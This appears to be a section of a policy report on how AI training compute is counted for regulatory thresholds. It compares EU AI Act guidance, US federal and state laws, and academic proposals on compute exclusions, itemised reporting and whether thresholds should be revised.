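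Casper and colleagues object that developers sometimes train several models with different setups and release whichever performs best. Training the rejected models is then part of how the developer arrived at the final one. The version of their paper for a 2025 machine learning workshop counts the rejected models. Another version counts only work upstream of the final system, which would exclude them, but still calls excluding them a loophole. The invented project therefore has two totals under their principles.

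The disagreement comes largely from different ideas of what the total is for. If it is meant to indicate capability, there is little reason to count the branches in full. Choosing the best of five full-size models helps, but nobody would expect the result to match a single run with five times the computation. If the total is meant to record all the computation a developer used, the branches belong in it.

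During the forward pass, each layer of a model produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs later. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and calculate them again when needed, which is called recomputation. The forward pass accounts for a third of the arithmetic in training, so repeating all of it would add a third to the total.

The Forum excludes recomputation because it only replaces stored information and doesn't make the model more capable, and the Commission excludes it too. Casper and colleagues would count it, since the hardware does perform the operations and any exclusion gives developers a way to leave out part of the process. Their argument is weaker here than for teacher models, because excluding recomputation can't hide a source of capability as excluding a teacher can. Under their rule, two developers could train identical models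 on identical data, and the one with less memory would report more computation.

### Work that only makes a model safer

Counting safety work toward the total would give a developer close to a threshold a reason to do less of it. Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude activities that reduce risks to society without making the model more capable. Their examples include removing child abuse material from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Developers would have to justify each exemption in a form that an auditor could check, because companies can present ordinary improvements as safety work.

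Erben and colleagues warn against such exemptions because they find it hard to separate safety techniques from techniques that improve capabilities, and because safety techniques can also improve capabilities. The European Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because these only diagnose a model. But it counts everything that directly contributes to parameter updates, including training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

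Safety training usually takes little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that for Llama 3.1 405B, supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and safety was only part of its purpose. The Commission's rule is easier to apply, and with amounts this small it would rarely discourage anyone from training a model to be safer.

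### Itemised reports

Casper and colleagues would also require developers to show how they calculated their totals. Their itemised report has an entry for each distinct activity in data curation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. The developer describes the activity and its purpose, explains any use of open resources, any claim that the work served only to reduce risk, and any estimates, and then gives the calculation and the resulting cost and compute. Casper and colleagues compare these reports to the records that companies send to financial regulators, and the estimates in them to the "fair value" that accountants assign to assets without a known price.

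This is the closest of the proposals here to a financial account. It would also make disagreements over what to include less damaging. Anyone with the separate figures for the invented project can calculate its total under each of the four sets of rules, which is impossible from a single declared total. A regulator that later changed its rules could recalculate old totals without asking developers for new figures. The Commission requires developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, but the annex does not require a breakdown by activity.

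The report would record spending as well as compute because Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for each. With a single limit, a developer could stay under it by switching between data written by people, which is expensive but needs no computation, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but needs a lot. Spending figures also help when a company buys answers from another developer's model, since it may not know how many operations they took but will know what it paid. The drawbacks are the extra paperwork and the risk of leaks, since the reports would give regulators a detailed picture of how a company develops its models.

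### Standards bodies and revisions

None of the four texts is a technical standard of the kind Jackson and colleagues requested from NIST, ISO and the IEEE in 2022. Three years later, Erben and colleagues still listed the lack of a standardised method as an open problem. Microsoft made the same complaint in its paper and urged the AI Office to support international work on a common method. None of the three standards bodies appears to have issued or begun a compute accounting standard since then.

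The European Commission's guidelines are easier to change than a formal standard. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission expects its list of exclusions to change with the technology, and may amend or withdraw the guidelines after a review.

There is no clear sign that it has done so. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, gives two dates in 2026 for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July. But the criterion it describes for general-purpose models, 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or audio, closely matches the one from 2025. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the final guidelines came out on 18 July 2025, so the second date may have the wrong year.

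## Reporting thresholds and how well compute indicates risk

What a developer includes in its compute total matters most when the total is close to a legal threshold. The European Union has two thresholds and counts compute differently for each. In the United States, a federal threshold lasted about fifteen months, and two states have since adopted their own.

### Thresholds in the European Union

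The lower European threshold is 10²³ FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model trained with more compute than this normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission chose compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The threshold is only an indication. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model may count as general-purpose even if its training took less than 10²³ FLOP.

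The higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. A developer can have two correct totals for the same model because the two thresholds count compute differently. The higher one uses cumulative training compute, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, while the lower one covers only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates.

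Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that they will reach it. Because they reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. They must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain their method. Erben and colleagues recommend notification at roughly the same point, because plans are too uncertain months earlier, and by the end of training, typically two to six months after it starts, the regulator can no longer act in advance. However, the regulator learns from an early notification how large the model will be but very little about what it will be able to do. This timing also depends on there being a distinct training run, and some developers may move to updating their models continuously.

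A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It has to supply the evidence and cannot rely on planned safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so the threshold mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has the burden of proof.

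A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission made the rule proportional because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. This allows a lot of further training on very large models. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so another company could use up to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it, more than the systemic-risk threshold, without becoming the provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the limit and expects the rule to matter more in future.

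These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (WSGR law firm alert, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can now demand information, test models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

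### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share red-teaming results. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, notes that the threshold was much lower, at 10²³, for models that used biological sequence data. A separate rule required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

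California adopted the 10²⁶ figure in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A year earlier, Newsom had questioned whether the cost and number of computations should decide which models to regulate, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recounts.

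The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that met two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models distilled from such a model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. This was a simple way to address the distillation loophole, because nobody had to work out how much of the teacher's compute to add to the student's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

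The federal order did not explain how to count operations. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or a margin of error. A developer could therefore correctly report different totals for the same model in California and in the EU.

### Compute as a first filter

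The 2022 idea of matching precautions to a model's scale is useful for safety only if scale is a reasonable guide to danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe a chain of three correlations. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, meaning they make smaller errors in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Each correlation has exceptions, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

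They still consider compute the best available way to choose which models to examine. It is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training, and cloud providers can help check it without seeing the model. It is also hard to manipulate, since using less of it with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. By contrast, a developer might be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable.

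Using more compute also costs more, which keeps most small companies and universities below the thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and 10²⁶ FLOP costs $70 million. These estimates are low, as Heim and Koessler partly acknowledge. The estimates assume an H100 rental price of $1.80 an hour and imply utilisation above 70%. At 40%, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost nearly $13 million. Staff and earlier experiments would add to either figure.

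Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to decide which models a developer must report and test, and the test results to decide which safeguards to require. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess their systemic risks. Counting users is an easy way to decide which platforms to examine, though some large ones may be fairly harmless.

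Transformer makes a practical argument for the same two-stage system. Without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which many startups could not afford. Most of those tests would be on models very unlikely to be dangerous. The number of users is a poor substitute for compute because nobody knows it until after release.

The AI Act mostly fits this description, although developers above its higher threshold must also reduce risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler accept some precautions at this stage, provided developers can drop them if testing later shows they are unnecessary.

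### From compute to capability and risk

The evidence is strongest for the link between compute and loss. Erben and colleagues cite Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs clearly led to lower loss. Compute is less closely linked to capabilities. It helps somewhat to predict average performance over many tasks, but it does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. This matters because many of the abilities that worry regulators are specific, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A high compute total suggests that a model is strong in general, but only testing can show whether it has a particular dangerous ability.

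Critics think the link between compute and risk is too weak to base regulation on. Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research arm, argued in a 2024 essay that the relationship between compute and capability was increasingly unpredictable. Cohere's paper draws on her work and lists small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beats Falcon with 180 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion.

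These comparisons use parameter counts, however, and a small model can take more compute to train than a large one if it trains on enough data. The smaller models are also newer, so the examples are good evidence that training methods have improved and that a fixed threshold therefore goes out of date. They are weaker evidence against using compute to find the most capable models at a given time. Transformer points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

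Cohere also cites tasks on which models got worse with more compute. Heim and Koessler reply that performance on some of these tasks improved again as models grew further. Cohere's complaint that no existing model was likely to reach the thresholds could apply only to the American one, because published estimates of GPT-4's training compute were already above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The objection is more convincing when it concerns risk. Cohere notes that other fields use thresholds where the measured quantity is clearly and directly related to harm, as with low birth weight in infants. The harm an AI model does also depends on its training data, the safety work behind it and the setting where people use it. Heim and Koessler agree, and want most AI rules to apply regardless of compute. For example, a biased hiring system can harm applicants even if it used little compute.

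Hooker also objects that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues respond by proposing thresholds that pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their proposal gives regulators a clear way to choose a number, but by making it they effectively accept that no particular amount of compute marks the point where a model becomes dangerous.

### Gains from post-training and longer answers

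Post-training can improve a model with very little compute. Training Tülu 405B on pairs of better and worse answers took about one 80,000th of the compute used to train the original model, which is too little to show up in a rounded notified total. Erben and colleagues compare this small amount of compute with a rise in the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. They don't specify whether the scores come from the 405B model or a smaller version, so the comparison is rough. The three-point gain is modest, but they warn that such techniques can improve particular abilities much more, including abilities relevant to systemic risk.

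According to Heim and Koessler, improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model just below the European threshold could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They nevertheless advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and measuring compute again for every modified version would take a lot of work. The largest addition they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model.

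The first of these reasons soon became weaker. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1 went to post-training, which had a disproportionately large effect on the model's reasoning. They say they would probably not have anticipated this shift a year earlier. As the share of post-training grows, a rule that counts only pre-training misses more of the computation that makes a model capable. The AI Act and SB 53 also count later training, so they are better suited to this change.

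Neither covers the computation a model uses when it answers. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or produces many answers from which a program selects the best. Producing 100 answers takes about 100 times as much computation as producing one, but adds nothing to the training total. If the developer then trains the model on the selected answers, that computation counts toward the AI Act's threshold.

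Erben and colleagues leave the computation used to run a model out of the thresholds because they expect downstream companies to decide how much to use. This argument is less convincing for models such as OpenAI's o1, because OpenAI itself built long reasoning into the product. Transformer suggests that regulators could count this computation too. Regulators would probably need a separate measure, such as FLOP per answer, because the total over a model's lifetime depends heavily on how many people use it.

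### Whether to raise or lower the thresholds

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability would have to fall over time. But the training compute of leading models has grown four- to five-fold a year and the price of computation has dropped, so more and more developers pass any fixed threshold. Regulators can thoroughly examine only a limited number of models, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Another reason is that society may learn to defend itself against abilities that were once dangerous.

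Whether the threshold should stay fixed or rise depends on whether the law is meant to track a fixed level of capability or the most advanced models of the day. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission has said that it does not consider this a fixed level, so a rising threshold fits that definition better.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because they thought the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. For the year from August 2025, their lowest projection was 25 models above 10²⁵, and their more aggressive projections were in the hundreds. Staff numbers support their concern about capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the EU's evaluation unit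 had only 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

A higher threshold would save the regulator less work than the number of models suggests. Models such as Llama 3.1 405B would no longer fall under the presumption, but if a model below the new threshold turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to identify it and make the case for designating it. At present, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have to notify the Commission themselves.

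A single increase would also soon be out of date. If training compute keeps growing four- to five-fold a year, leading models will use ten times as much in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold every six months, and discuss tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. A tied threshold would rise automatically as training runs grew, but developers would find it harder to plan, and leading companies could influence the threshold through what they disclosed.

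Erben and colleagues also consider thresholds based on training cost or benchmark scores. A cost threshold would need adjusting too, because the price of a given amount of computation falls by about a quarter each year. There is also no agreement on which costs to include. Benchmark scores measure capabilities more directly, but they are available only after training, and a developer can deliberately make a model underperform. Erben and colleagues see more promise in using a varied set of benchmarks alongside compute.

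The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, without reopening the whole AI Act. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), and the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported in February 2026 that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the following months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). There is no sign that it has adopted a new figure since.
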